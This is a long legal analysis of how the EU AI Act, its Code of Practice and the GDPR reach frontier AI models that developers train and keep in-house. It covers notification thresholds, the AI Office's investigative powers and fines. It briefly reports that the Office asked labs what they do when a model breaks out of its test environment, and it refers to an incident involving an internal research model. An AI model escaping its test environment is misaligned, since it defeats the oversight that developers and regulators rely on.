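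When a company must notify the Commission depends on when it knows that its model will reach the threshold. The guidelines require notification once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold. This standard is looser than the Act's, since a company can foresee something it does not yet know. The difference hardly matters for a run planned at six times the threshold. It could matter for one planned at 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold but might pass it if the estimate is slightly low. The Commission wants providers in that position to monitor their compute and notify if the forecast changes.

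In its notification, the company must give its compute estimate to two significant figures, here 6.2 × 10^25, and explain how it made the estimate. It submits the notification through EU SEND, the European Commission's platform for confidential documents. If the company expects its model to lag behind the best models, it can include forecast test results as evidence that the model will not have high-impact capabilities. However, its duties continue while the Commission considers this evidence, and it cannot obtain an exemption by promising good safeguards.

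The rules on which training compute to count matter greatly for in-house models. Providers must include the compute they spent on generating synthetic training data that isn't public, even for samples they discarded. They need not include failed experiments, safety tests or the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one. A company could therefore train a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, keep it in-house, and use it to teach a smaller model that it sells. If the smaller model's own training takes 6 × 10^24 operations and generating its data takes another 2 × 10^24, the total is 8 × 10^24, which is too low for the smaller model to be presumed to carry systemic risk. It could still carry systemic risk if its capabilities matched those of the most advanced models, but the company would have no compute figure to report for it, and the larger model would never have reached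 the market.

The Commission could also expect a notification because of a model version that has never left the company. Suppose a company already sells a model in Europe that took 8 × 10^24 operations to train, and then spends another 4 × 10^24 on further training of an in-house version. The Commission regards both versions as one model, so it would expect a notification once the total reached 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The exclusion for models in development would not apply, since the model is already on the market. The company's best objection would be that the copy its customers use never passed the threshold.

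### Release, indecision and permanent secrecy

If the company behind the 90-day run intends to sell the resulting model in Europe, it should notify the Commission. For the start of the regime in August 2025, the guidelines called for notifications from providers that were training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing" it on the market. Recital 112 supports this, because one purpose of notification is to let the AI Office "anticipate the placing on the market" of such models. A court would probably accept that "provider" in Article 52 includes a company that is on its way to becoming one, despite the possible objection that, read literally, the word does not yet apply to it. Otherwise the early deadline would have almost no effect.

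The same reasoning excludes a company that intends to sell the model only in the United States and has taken steps to keep it out of European products, because the AI Office has no market placement to anticipate. The threshold number of operations and the danger that the model escapes during training are the same in both cases.

A company that has not decided whether to release a model in the EU is harder to classify. Many frontier developers must be in this position much of the time, because research models become products when they turn out well. The Act does not specify how firm a plan has to be, and a rule that depended only on a formal decision would encourage companies to postpone it until the week of the launch. It would be better to look at outward signs, such as a product roadmap, talks with European customers, or a revenue forecast for the model in an investor presentation. If these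 point to a European release, the Commission can reasonably treat the company as a future provider. Otherwise, the two weeks should start when the company decides to release the model there, or when the signs become clear.

A company in doubt would be sensible to notify. Preparing an estimate and a page explaining the calculation costs almost nothing compared with a training run. The company might hesitate because others could argue that, by notifying, it has accepted provider status and all the obligations in Article 55. It could reduce that risk by stating in the notification that it is notifying as a precaution and has not decided to place the model on the Union market.

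A company that will never release the model is not a provider and, under the Act's text, has nothing to notify. The argument from recital 97 could change this if the company uses the model in a system in the Union, but only once that use begins, not during training. The Commission's guidelines do not contradict this. They consistently address the lifecycle duties to providers, and even their offer of informal cooperation during training is meant to ensure "timely market placement".

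SSI doesn't quite fit this last description, because it has only promised not to release anything yet. Each large pre-training run produces a separate model, so what SSI intends to do with the model matters for each run. A model that SSI trains only to learn from it is a permanent in-house model. But the run meant to produce the superintelligence would be for a future product, and if SSI planned to sell that product in Europe, it would have to notify the Commission once it knew the run's compute. Nobody may know in advance which run that will be. A laboratory might regard each run as another experiment until the results come in, and then truthfully tell the Commission that it had no earlier plan to sell the model.

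### Releasing a model after years in-house

When such a company later places its model on the Union market, it becomes the provider of a model whose lifecycle began long before. The consequences of anything it failed to do before then depend on whether it had a duty to do it at the time.

If the company planned a European release all along, it should have notified the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would pass the threshold. If it did not, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and fine the company for the missing notification. According to the guidelines, the duties for systemic-risk models also apply from the moment the model met the test, which in the example would be no later than 15 May. The company would have to explain what it did about risk and security from that date, not just from the launch.

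If the company honestly had no plan to release the model in the EU, its silence was lawful, and a later release does not change that. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits punishing people for conduct that was not an offence at the time, and the EU courts have applied the same principle to large fines on companies in competition cases. The Commission could still suspect that the plan was older than the company admits, and the case would then depend more on internal emails and investor documents than on the wording of the Act.

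Even a company that acted in good faith should notify the Commission within two weeks of deciding to release its model. By launch day it also needs evaluations, adequate security and an account of how it trained and tested the model. It can test the finished model for dangerous capabilities as well as if it had been a provider from the start, but securing the model at that stage cannot undo a theft two years earlier.

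Training data may be the worst problem. A company that gathered its data without checking whether copyright holders had opted out of text and data mining, and kept poor records, will struggle to comply with Article 53 and can't easily repair either fault. Under the guidelines, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 need not retrain them where that is impossible or disproportionate, as long as they disclose and justify the gaps. There is no similar concession for a model that a company trains in private now and releases in 2028. A developer that might later enter the EU market would therefore do well to keep the records that Article 53 requires, even while it has no duty to.

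### The Code of Practice before release

The Code of Practice is more explicit than the Act about development. Its safety chapter, which Pistillo quotes, covers a model's entire lifecycle, including the time before it reaches the market. Signatories plan lighter checks at set points during training, such as when it reaches a given amount of compute, and continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. In principle, a signatory that found an unacceptable risk on day 40 of the example would have to stop the run or reduce the risk before continuing.

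The Code also requires signatories to report on each systemic-risk model they place on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. From these reports, the AI Office could learn that a company had used a released model to build an unreleased one, or was using an unreleased model to improve a released one. The reports may be the Office's most practical source of information about in-house models at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

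The Code does not necessarily cover every model these companies keep in-house. Pistillo warns against confusing a covered model's pre-release duties with the question of whether the Act covers a model that stays in-house. Signatories use the Code to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55, and its key terms come from the Act. If a signatory is training a future product, the lifecycle commitments apply. If it is training a model that it will never release, the AI Office could base an argument on the Code's references to use, but the company can reply that the Act imposes no duties on it for that model, so it has no compliance to demonstrate.

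A developer outside the Act gains no legal duties by signing the Code. SSI could adopt the Code's methods and announce that it has done so, but the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and breaking a voluntary commitment is not in itself a breach. Even if the Commission used its power to give the Code general validity throughout the Union, the Code would apply only to companies with duties under Articles 53 and 55, and SSI would have none. Signing could still help a developer that expects to release a model in Europe eventually. The guidelines provide that commitments a company has carried out under the Code may reduce a later fine, and a company that had followed the Code since its first large training run would already have most of the evidence it needs for a European launch.

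## What the AI Office can demand, test and punish

The AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, test the models and ask for changes, and the European Commission can fine providers that refuse. Almost none of these powers can be used against a developer that is not a provider. National regulators cannot enforce the chapter on models either, because the Commission has exclusive competence to do so, according to its guidelines, and leaves the work to the AI Office.

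*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers, all backed by fines. The Office can demand documents, run tests and issue orders. The Commission's scientific panel can issue an alert before any of these steps.

| Stage | Legal condition | Who must act or comply |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or meets the test for systemic risk | The AI Office receives the alert and may follow it up |
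| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission wants the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, or other information necessary to assess the provider's compliance | The provider of the model concerned, or its representative |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Office is investigating systemic risks at Union level | The provider of the model concerned, or its representative |
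| Measures (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate; mitigation also requires a serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation | The provider |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the rules, or refused information, access or a measure | The provider |

### The scientific panel's alert

The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page. The Commission's *Article 90* page sets out two grounds for an alert. Both concern the model, and neither mentions the market, so the panel could warn the Office about a model that nobody outside the developer has used. The alert may include information the panel has gathered on its own initiative, such as reports of a large chip delivery.

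An alert must also give the point of contact of the model's provider, which assumes that there is one. A court would probably treat this as a formality, since the panel needs only grounds for suspicion. For a company like SSI, an address in Palo Alto would be enough.

Other ways of reporting concerns to the Office work less well for unreleased models. Under Article 89, companies that build AI systems on someone else's model can complain about its provider, as the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains, but a developer that releases nothing has no such customers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notice describes the Office's whistleblower tool as being for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. An engineer at a developer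 with no product might not fit that description, though the Office would be unlikely to ignore a credible tip for that reason.

After an alert, the Commission may use its other powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". This wording is broad, but those powers still have their own conditions.

### Designation as a systemic-risk model

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as one with systemic risk. *Recital 113*, as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows this when the Commission discovers a model that it did not know about or that the provider failed to report. The Commission could judge most of the criteria for designation, such as size, training compute and capabilities, even if the model were not on sale, so in principle it might designate an unreleased model.

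A designation would not make the developer a provider, because it determines only the model's class. If the Commission could make a company a provider by designating its model, the definition of placing on the market would no longer matter for the most powerful models, and nothing in the Act's articles suggests that the legislature intended this. A designation would hardly change even the class of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, because the Act already presumes that such a model poses systemic risk.

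However, a designation could have an indirect effect through recital 97, which exempts purely internal processes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, added the condition that the model must not be one with systemic risk. On this reading, if staff in Dublin use an assistant built on an unreleased model below the compute threshold, a designation would remove the exemption. The model would then count as placed on the market under the recital's sentence on integration.

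This is the Commission's clearest support for the view that the exemption does not protect the most dangerous models. But the Commission left the extra condition out of the example on internal use in its later, more formal guidelines of July 2025, so it is uncertain whether it still holds that view. The argument also depends on a system being in service in the Union, so it does not reach a developer whose staff and computers are all in California.

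### Questioning a developer about its status

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request information from "the provider of the general-purpose AI model concerned". Its request must state the legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Under the Act's definition of "provider", included in the unofficial edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, this means a company that has placed a model on the market. However, the Commission may need to question a company to find out whether it has done so.

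There are good arguments for allowing such a question. Whether a company is a provider is the first step in assessing its compliance, and Article 91 covers any information necessary for that assessment. After an alert, the Commission may also use its powers to assess a model that is only suspected of meeting the test for systemic risk. And if a company could end an inquiry by denying that it was a provider, the companies with the most to hide could avoid scrutiny.

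Article 91, however, names the provider every time it mentions who must answer. The EU legislature wrote a wider power into the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets the Commission question the platform under suspicion and any other business that may know something relevant. Article 91 does not extend to a developer's customers, investors or cloud company, any of which could confirm whether the developer supplies its model in Europe.

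A court might well allow a limited request for information if the Commission had some evidence that the company had supplied a model in the EU, such as an invoice to a bank in Frankfurt. It would be much less likely to uphold a fine for not answering if the company turned out not to be a provider, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine only providers. A developer that is certain it is not a provider can therefore leave the request unanswered, but one that has overlooked a pilot customer in Munich risks a fine for the refusal itself.

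The Commission could write to SSI without relying on Article 91 and ask whether it has supplied a model to anyone in the Union. SSI would have no duty to reply, but a short, truthful "no" would take little effort.

OpenAI and Anthropic cannot use this defence, because they are already providers of other models. The Commission can ask them for anything necessary to assess their compliance, which may include information about an in-house model if it shares a pre-training run with a model on sale or was used to train one. But a request for everything a provider knows about an unrelated research model would be hard to justify under Article 91.

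### Testing a model from the inside

The AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first concerns the provider's compliance. The second concerns only systemic risks at Union level and mentions neither a provider nor a breach, so it is the best basis in the Act for testing an unreleased model.

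The article requires only the provider or its representative to give access, and the Commission can fine only a provider for refusing. The Office could perhaps evaluate the model of a developer that is not a provider, but only if the developer volunteered a copy or a copy leaked.

Against a provider, the power is formidable. The Commission may request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains its procedural rules, spells out what this can involve:

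- the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while an evaluator is interacting with the model;
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission must specify the access it wants and a deadline. It may require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, and the provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation. To check their independence, the Commission must look at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. The contract check could exclude many of the people best qualified to test frontier models, since AI companies are their usual clients.

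Employee-level access matters for models that companies keep in-house. Suppose a provider sells a model with safety training and lets its engineers use a version without it. If both versions come from the same large pre-training run, the Commission regards them as one model, so it could argue that an evaluation of "the model concerned" includes the engineers' version. The company might answer that the model concerned is the version its customers use, but the wording of the implementing regulation favours the Commission, because it refers to internal access and to all the elements of the model necessary for the evaluation.

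The regulation cannot extend beyond the Act it depends on. All its provisions apply to providers, so it gives the Commission no access to a model that the company has never supplied and that came from a separate pre-training run.

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. That is right if the developer intends to release the model in the Union and a court accepts the Commission's view that a provider's duties begin during training. Stan also describes the powers as applying to companies that offer a model in the EU, which excludes developers that never will offer one there.

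### Orders to mitigate, restrict, withdraw or recall

If questions and tests reveal a problem, the Commission may, under the text on its *Article 93* page, ask a provider to comply with Article 53 or appoint a European representative under Article 54. It may also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, or to restrict the model's supply on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Although these are called requests, a provider can be punished for ignoring one.

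The Commission can ask a provider to meet certain duties, but these don't include the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. To enforce those, it must either ask for mitigation measures, which requires an evaluation first, or impose a fine. A provider can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, a formal conversation with the Office before any order. The Commission can make those commitments binding and end the matter.

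The strongest of these measures have no effect on a model that was never on the market. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as getting it back from deployers or disabling it. The Act doesn't define either term for models, but they presumably mean something similar. A developer that has supplied its model to nobody has no sales to stop and no copies to get back. If the Commission ordered SSI to withdraw its model from the Union market, SSI could comply without doing anything, and its researchers could keep using the model.

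The result is hardly better if a model counts as on the market only because staff in Dublin use it. The company could obey a withdrawal order by ending the Dublin office's access. Its engineers in California could keep using the model, even to train a more powerful one, and the risk of theft or escape would not change.

Mitigation would be more useful because it could include better security or limits on what a model may do inside the company. Article 93 does not restrict mitigation to the model's sale. A provider might even have to suspend some internal uses, although it would object that the Act regulates the market and not its research. But again, only a provider can be ordered to mitigate, and the order depends on an evaluation that a developer outside the Act could refuse.

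The implementing regulation adds a faster procedure, under which the Commission may order interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These can include preventing a model from becoming available on the market. The Commission must first find, on an initial view of the evidence, that a provider has infringed the Act, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

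This power could stop the launch of a dangerous model, but not its use in a laboratory. Its legal basis is also doubtful. Article 101 allows the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may lead to fines, but a power to block a product for reasons of urgency seems to go beyond that. A provider whose product was blocked could argue that only the legislature can create such a power. The Commission would probably answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict supply, and that the regulation only settles when it may do so.

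### Procedural rights

Article 94 gives providers of general-purpose models the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation, which applies to ordinary products. The authority must give reasons for a measure, explain how to challenge it and, unless the matter is urgent, hear the company before acting. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the implementing regulation, the provider then has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and may ask to see the Commission's file.

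These rights formally belong to providers, but a developer that denies being one would still have them, because the EU Charter guarantees every person access to their file and a hearing before an authority takes a measure against them. The developer could use its 50 pages to argue that it has never supplied a model in the Union, and replying would not be an admission that it had.

### The fine for a company with no revenue

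The ceiling for a fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. If T is the annual turnover, the ceiling is

max(0.03 × T, €15 million).

For a company with no revenue, 3% of turnover is zero, so the maximum fine is €15 million. The percentage sets the maximum only when turnover exceeds €500 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

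The maximum fine of €15 million is about $17 million at $1.15 to the euro, or between 0.2% and 0.25% of the $7 billion to $8 billion that SSI has raised. That is a little more than the roughly $14 million it would cost to rent chips for a training run that just reaches the systemic-risk threshold. A 90-day run on 20,000 chips would cost $86 million at the same hourly price, five times the fine. A company in SSI's position could regard the fine as a modest addition to the cost of training.

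The low ceiling can still apply after a company's first sale, because the formula uses the previous year's turnover. If a company with no revenue launched a product that earned billions in its first year, a fine during that year could not exceed €15 million.

Article 101 sets the same ceiling for every kind of breach, so Christoph is mistaken in giving a lower one, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access. Article 101 also does not provide for daily penalties. It mentions "periodic penalty payments" when listing the factors that determine the amount, but the sentence that creates the power to penalise covers only fines. The Commission could try to fine a provider again for refusing a new request, but the penalty would not rise automatically with each day of refusal.

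The provider must also have acted intentionally or negligently. A developer could argue that the meaning of recital 97 is unsettled and that it honestly believed it was outside the Act. In competition cases the EU courts have been unsympathetic to companies that relied on mistaken legal advice, but an unclear text should at least reduce the fine. When setting the fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase it.

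The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing breach the period starts only when the breach ends. Each request for information or access restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. A company that secretly supplied its model to a single European customer in 2026 could therefore face a fine well into the 2030s.

### Collecting a fine abroad

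Collecting a fine within the Union is straightforward. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a Commission decision that requires a company to pay money is enforceable through the civil procedure of the member state concerned. The Commission does not have to sue before it enforces the decision against a bank account in Ireland, a debt that a German customer owes the company, or shares in a European subsidiary.

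A provider might have none of these. It could sell access to its model over the internet from California, take payment through an American bank and never appoint the representative that Article 54 requires. The Commission could send its decision to California but would probably struggle to collect the fine. American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. California's statute on recognising foreign money judgments excludes fines, and a Commission decision isn't a court judgment in any case.

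A representative must cooperate with the AI Office and supply information, but Article 101 of the AI Act does not make it liable for the provider's fine, so having one would not necessarily make the fine easier to collect. The Commission would have a better chance of collecting from a subsidiary in Dublin. In competition law, it can often treat a parent company and its subsidiary as a single undertaking and hold both liable. A court might not apply the same approach under the AI Act, because Article 101 mentions only the provider, but the parent's shares in the subsidiary could still be seized.

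The Commission has five years to enforce a final decision imposing a fine, but any step to collect the money, including one that a member state takes at its request, restarts the period. The implementing regulation sets an overall limit on such restarts for imposing a fine, but not for collecting one. If the company later opened an office in Paris, the Commission could demand payment. A fine of €15 million would be a small expense for a company with billions in the bank that wanted to sell in Europe.

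### Powers over in-house AI systems

The Office also has powers over AI systems, and for these it matters less that the developer has placed no model on the market. Under Article 75, as amended in 2026 (European Commission, *Article 75*), the AI Office alone supervises most AI systems based on a general-purpose model if the same provider, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model. The Office's role was narrower before the amendment. An assistant that an American developer builds on its own model and gives to its engineers in Dublin seems to fit the new description, since the developer is the provider of that system.

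The company could object that it is not the provider of the *model*. Article 75 does not clearly require it to be, since the test is whether the same provider *developed* the model and the system, and the company is a provider of the system. If the objection succeeded, the Irish authorities would supervise the assistant instead, so the company would gain little.

The amending law gives the Office much stronger investigative powers over these systems than it has over models. The Office can require information by a formal decision, and order a company to give access to its AI systems and explain them. It can also require the company to keep documents and enter its business premises in the Union. During an inspection, officials may copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with help from the police if someone obstructs them and with a judge's permission where national law requires it. By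 contrast, the articles on general-purpose models give the Office no power to enter premises.

An inspection in Dublin could uncover a contract with a European customer, or evidence that staff had been using an unreleased model to assess job applicants. The amendment allows the Office to use information from such an investigation only for the purposes of the AI Act, but those include enforcing the chapter on models. Supervising ordinary office-assistant software could thus give the Office the evidence it needs to show that the software's developer is a provider of the underlying model.

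The Office could not use this as a pretext. It has these powers to supervise AI systems, so an inspection needs a purpose connected with the rules for systems, such as investigating a suspected breach of a ban, and the Office must state that purpose. It can enter premises only in the Union, which excludes SSI's offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

For a small company without revenue, the fines for AI systems are even weaker than those for models. The ordinary maximum for most breaches is €15 million or 3% of turnover, but the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* limits fines on small and medium-sized companies to whichever figure is *lower*. With no turnover, that is

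min(0.03 × €0, €15 million) = €0.

A company with fewer than 250 employees can qualify as small or medium-sized even if it holds billions in cash, because it only has to stay below one of two limits, on turnover or on its balance sheet. With about 50 people and no revenue, SSI would meet both the staff and turnover limits. The only obvious obstacle is a rule that can add the figures of large corporate shareholders to the company's own. If that rule does not apply, the Office could inspect any offices SSI opened in Dublin but could not fine the company for breaches found there.

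Daily penalties may partly fill this gap. The Office can use them to compel a company to answer questions or admit inspectors, and they can reach 5% of its average daily income or annual turnover. SSI has no turnover, but it could have income from its savings. If a company earned 4% a year on $5 billion, it would receive about $548,000 a day, so the penalties could reach about $27,000 a day, or $10 million a year. This calculation holds only if "income" includes interest, which the amendment does not specify.

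### The first requests

According to the European Commission's answers to questions about the Act, the AI Office received information from providers and held technical dialogues with them about systemic risk before its enforcement powers began. On 24 August 2026, it started making formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the Union, notes that these were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which implies that the Office also wrote to providers of ordinary general-purpose models.

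A model provider would be unwise to treat a request under Article 91 as optional, though the word "request" could suggest that it is. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for failing to comply. For AI systems, the amended Act distinguishes a simple request, which a company may decline, from a binding decision, but Article 91 makes no such distinction for models.

The Commission did not publish a list of recipients. Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received requests at the end of August, probably as part of the same round. The Office asked how they test models for cybersecurity risks, what prevents a model from taking unapproved actions, and what they do when a model breaks out of its test environment.

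These questions bear directly on unreleased models. An internal research model was involved in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could hardly explain its safeguards fully without discussing that model. But all three reported recipients already had other models on the Union market, so the Office could write to them as providers.

In early December the Commission was still preparing its first formal cases, so it had not yet imposed a fine. It is harder to tell whether it has used its power to test a model, because Article 92 does not require the Office to announce an evaluation. For AI systems, by contrast, the amended Act requires the Office to publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments.

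### Thirty-six people

According to Stan, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers began. SSI employs more people than that. Mätzler reports that the Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. The Office can also bring in outside experts, but Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Christoph also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

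The 2026 amendment made the shortage more pressing by also giving the Office exclusive supervision of many AI systems. It requires the EU to give the Office "adequate resources", but does not set a figure or override the normal budget procedure. When an AI system breaks the rules, the Office can recover the cost of its investigation from the company responsible. It cannot do so for models, for which a single evaluation could take weeks of specialist work and a great deal of computing.

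With so few people, the Office has good reason to concentrate on models that millions of Europeans use and on companies that have already sent it their documents. If a developer had never contacted it, staff would have to find out whether the company had a powerful model and then prove that it had supplied that model to someone in the Union. Without that proof, the Office would have no authority to demand a test, however powerful the model was.

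## Other European laws that do not depend on a release

A company that does not supply its model to anyone can still collect Europeans' personal data, send technology out of the Union or damage other people's computers. European laws cover each of these activities whether or not the company places the model on the market. These laws give national authorities and private claimants powers that the AI Office lacks, but the legislature did not write any of them to deal with dangerous models.

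How much these laws bind a developer depends heavily on whether it has an office in Europe. Suppose two American companies each train a systemic-risk model and supply it to no one. One employs forty engineers in Dublin, who help build the model and use it every day. The other does all its work in California and has no staff, servers or subsidiaries in the EU.

### Data protection and the Dublin office

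The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything an organisation does with information about an identifiable person, including collecting and storing it. Frontier developers train their models on huge quantities of web text, much of which concerns real people. In July, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which national authorities agree on common interpretations, addressed this practice in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The guidelines confirm that the GDPR applies when a developer scrapes personal data, that is, copies it from websites automatically. A developer that hires a contractor to do the scraping usually remains responsible for it, and one that trains on somebody else's dataset is responsible for its own use of the data.

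The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish authority, divides a model's life into two phases, development and deployment, neither of which requires a customer. Development includes writing code, collecting data and training, and deployment includes any later use of the model.

Article 3(1) applies the GDPR to processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the Union, even if the processing happens elsewhere. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019) require only a stable arrangement and some real activity for an establishment, and one employee can be enough. But the processing must be connected with the work done in Europe. That connection is easy to show for the forty engineers in Dublin, because they are building the model for which their employer collects the data, but would be much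 harder to show for an office that only lobbies politicians. Under the guidelines, revenue that a European office raises can also help establish the connection, but a developer with no product has no such revenue.

The company with the Dublin office therefore needs a legal basis for its training data. Most developers rely on their "legitimate interest", which must outweigh the interests of the people concerned. According to the EDPB, the interest must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real, not speculative. Developing a chatbot to help users qualifies. A company that will say only that it hopes to build superintelligence one day might have difficulty with this test, since it would have to explain its purpose to a regulator in some detail.

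The developer would also have to publish a notice about its scraping, even if it cannot contact everyone whose data it scraped, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out in a commentary on the draft guidelines. The AI Act does not require even a public notice from a developer that isn't a provider.

Sensitive data, such as information about a person's health or political opinions, creates a greater legal risk for developers. The GDPR prohibits its use unless a specific exception applies, and the Court of Justice has held that one sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under the prohibition. The EDPB suggests some tolerance for sensitive data collected incidentally, if the developer takes serious measures to exclude and delete it.

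The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* describes a Commission proposal that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to train AI, subject to conditions. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data for companies that cannot identify the people concerned. Agence Europe (2026) reported in April that the member states opposed the new article on training. Dropping the article would change little for a careful developer, because the EDPB already accepts legitimate interest in principle.

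### Orders to erase a model

The Irish data protection authority can demand information, enter the Dublin office and ban the company from processing the data. Under Article 83, the maximum fine for a serious breach, with T as the annual worldwide turnover, is

max(0.04 × T, €20 million).

A company without revenue therefore risks up to €20 million, a third more than under the AI Act's chapter on models.

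An order to delete the model could cost far more than the fine. At the rental price used earlier, a 90-day run on 20,000 chips costs $86 million, nearly four times the maximum fine of about $23 million. The EDPB says an authority may order a company to erase the unlawful part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset, the model, or both. The order must be proportionate. To judge this, the authority may consider the risks for the people concerned, the gravity of the breach, the volume of data, whether the measure is technically and financially feasible, and whether the company could put things right in another way, such as by retraining the model.

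A milder order, such as one to remove particular people from the model, would be difficult to carry out. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) notes the EDPB's admission that nobody can yet easily make a model unlearn what it has learned. The company could also use this difficulty to argue that any effective order would be disproportionate. An authority would probably hesitate to destroy a very expensive model over a breach that a fine and better filtering could address.

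The company's best defence is that its model is anonymous. If nobody can extract training data about individuals with any means they are reasonably likely to use, and the model's answers are very unlikely to contain such data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's use. The authority could still punish the unlawful training. An in-house model has fewer users who might extract personal data, which helps the company, but those users have the weights and can try methods that API customers can't.

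If the model does contain personal data, the GDPR requires the company to secure the weights as it would any other personal data, which is close to one of the AI Act's main safety duties. The company must also normally report a theft to the authority within 72 hours, unless the theft is unlikely to put people at risk. However, the required level of security depends on what a thief might learn about the people in the training data, not on whether the thief could use the model to cause other harm, such as attacking a power grid.

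The same limit applies to every order under the GDPR. Deleting a model removes its dangers, but the company could then train an equally dangerous one on lawful data and still comply with the order. If it trained only on physics papers and synthetic text, with all personal data removed, the authority would have no reason to intervene.

### Scraping Europeans' data from California

The company in California has no establishment in the Union, so the GDPR can apply to it only under Article 3(2). This covers foreign companies that process the data of people in the Union to offer them goods or services, or in connection with monitoring their behaviour there. The company offers nothing to anyone, so only the monitoring condition could apply to it.

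Copying Europeans' web pages is not enough to bring a company under the article, as the authorities have interpreted it so far. According to the EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope, the company must also be targeting people in the Union. The guidelines add that not all online collection of these people's data counts as monitoring, and that the company's purpose matters, especially whether it will use the data to analyse their behaviour or profile them. Recital 24 of the GDPR similarly refers to tracking people on the internet and then perhaps profiling them, "particularly in order to take decisions concerning her or him".

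On that reading, a developer that scrapes a forum to teach a model grammar, facts and programming is not monitoring the forum's members, because it is not trying to learn how any particular member behaves.

The best case for the opposite view is Clearview AI, an American company that scrapes photographs of faces from the web and sells police forces a tool for searching them. Meyer (2021) reports that Clearview said in May 2021 that it had never had a contract with an EU customer and was not available to customers there, although Sweden's privacy authority had found the Swedish police's use of the app illegal. European authorities applied the GDPR anyway. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million and issued four orders backed by further penalties, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The Dutch authority also treated Clearview's failure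 to appoint an EU representative as a breach.

A British court has since interpreted monitoring very broadly. The UK's privacy regulator had fined Clearview about £7.5 million under the GDPR and its British successor, but a lower tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025). It held that passively collecting, sorting and storing data by automated means, with no human watching, can be monitoring if the purpose is to allow profiling later, even by somebody else. The judges agreed that a hotel camera monitors guests even if nobody ever views the recording.

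A regulator could try to extend this to language models. A developer's crawlers also visit websites constantly, and its model may be able to output a lot of information about a person whose posts it was trained on. A frontier model can profile people.

But Clearview arranged its data by face so that clients could find out about individuals, and the Upper Tribunal relied on this. Training data is not normally organised by person, and the developer keeps it to teach a model general abilities. If the mere possibility of later profiling were enough, nearly any large collection of text about Europeans would count as monitoring, and the EDPB's statement that online collection does not automatically count would mean very little. The British judgment also does not bind EU authorities or courts.

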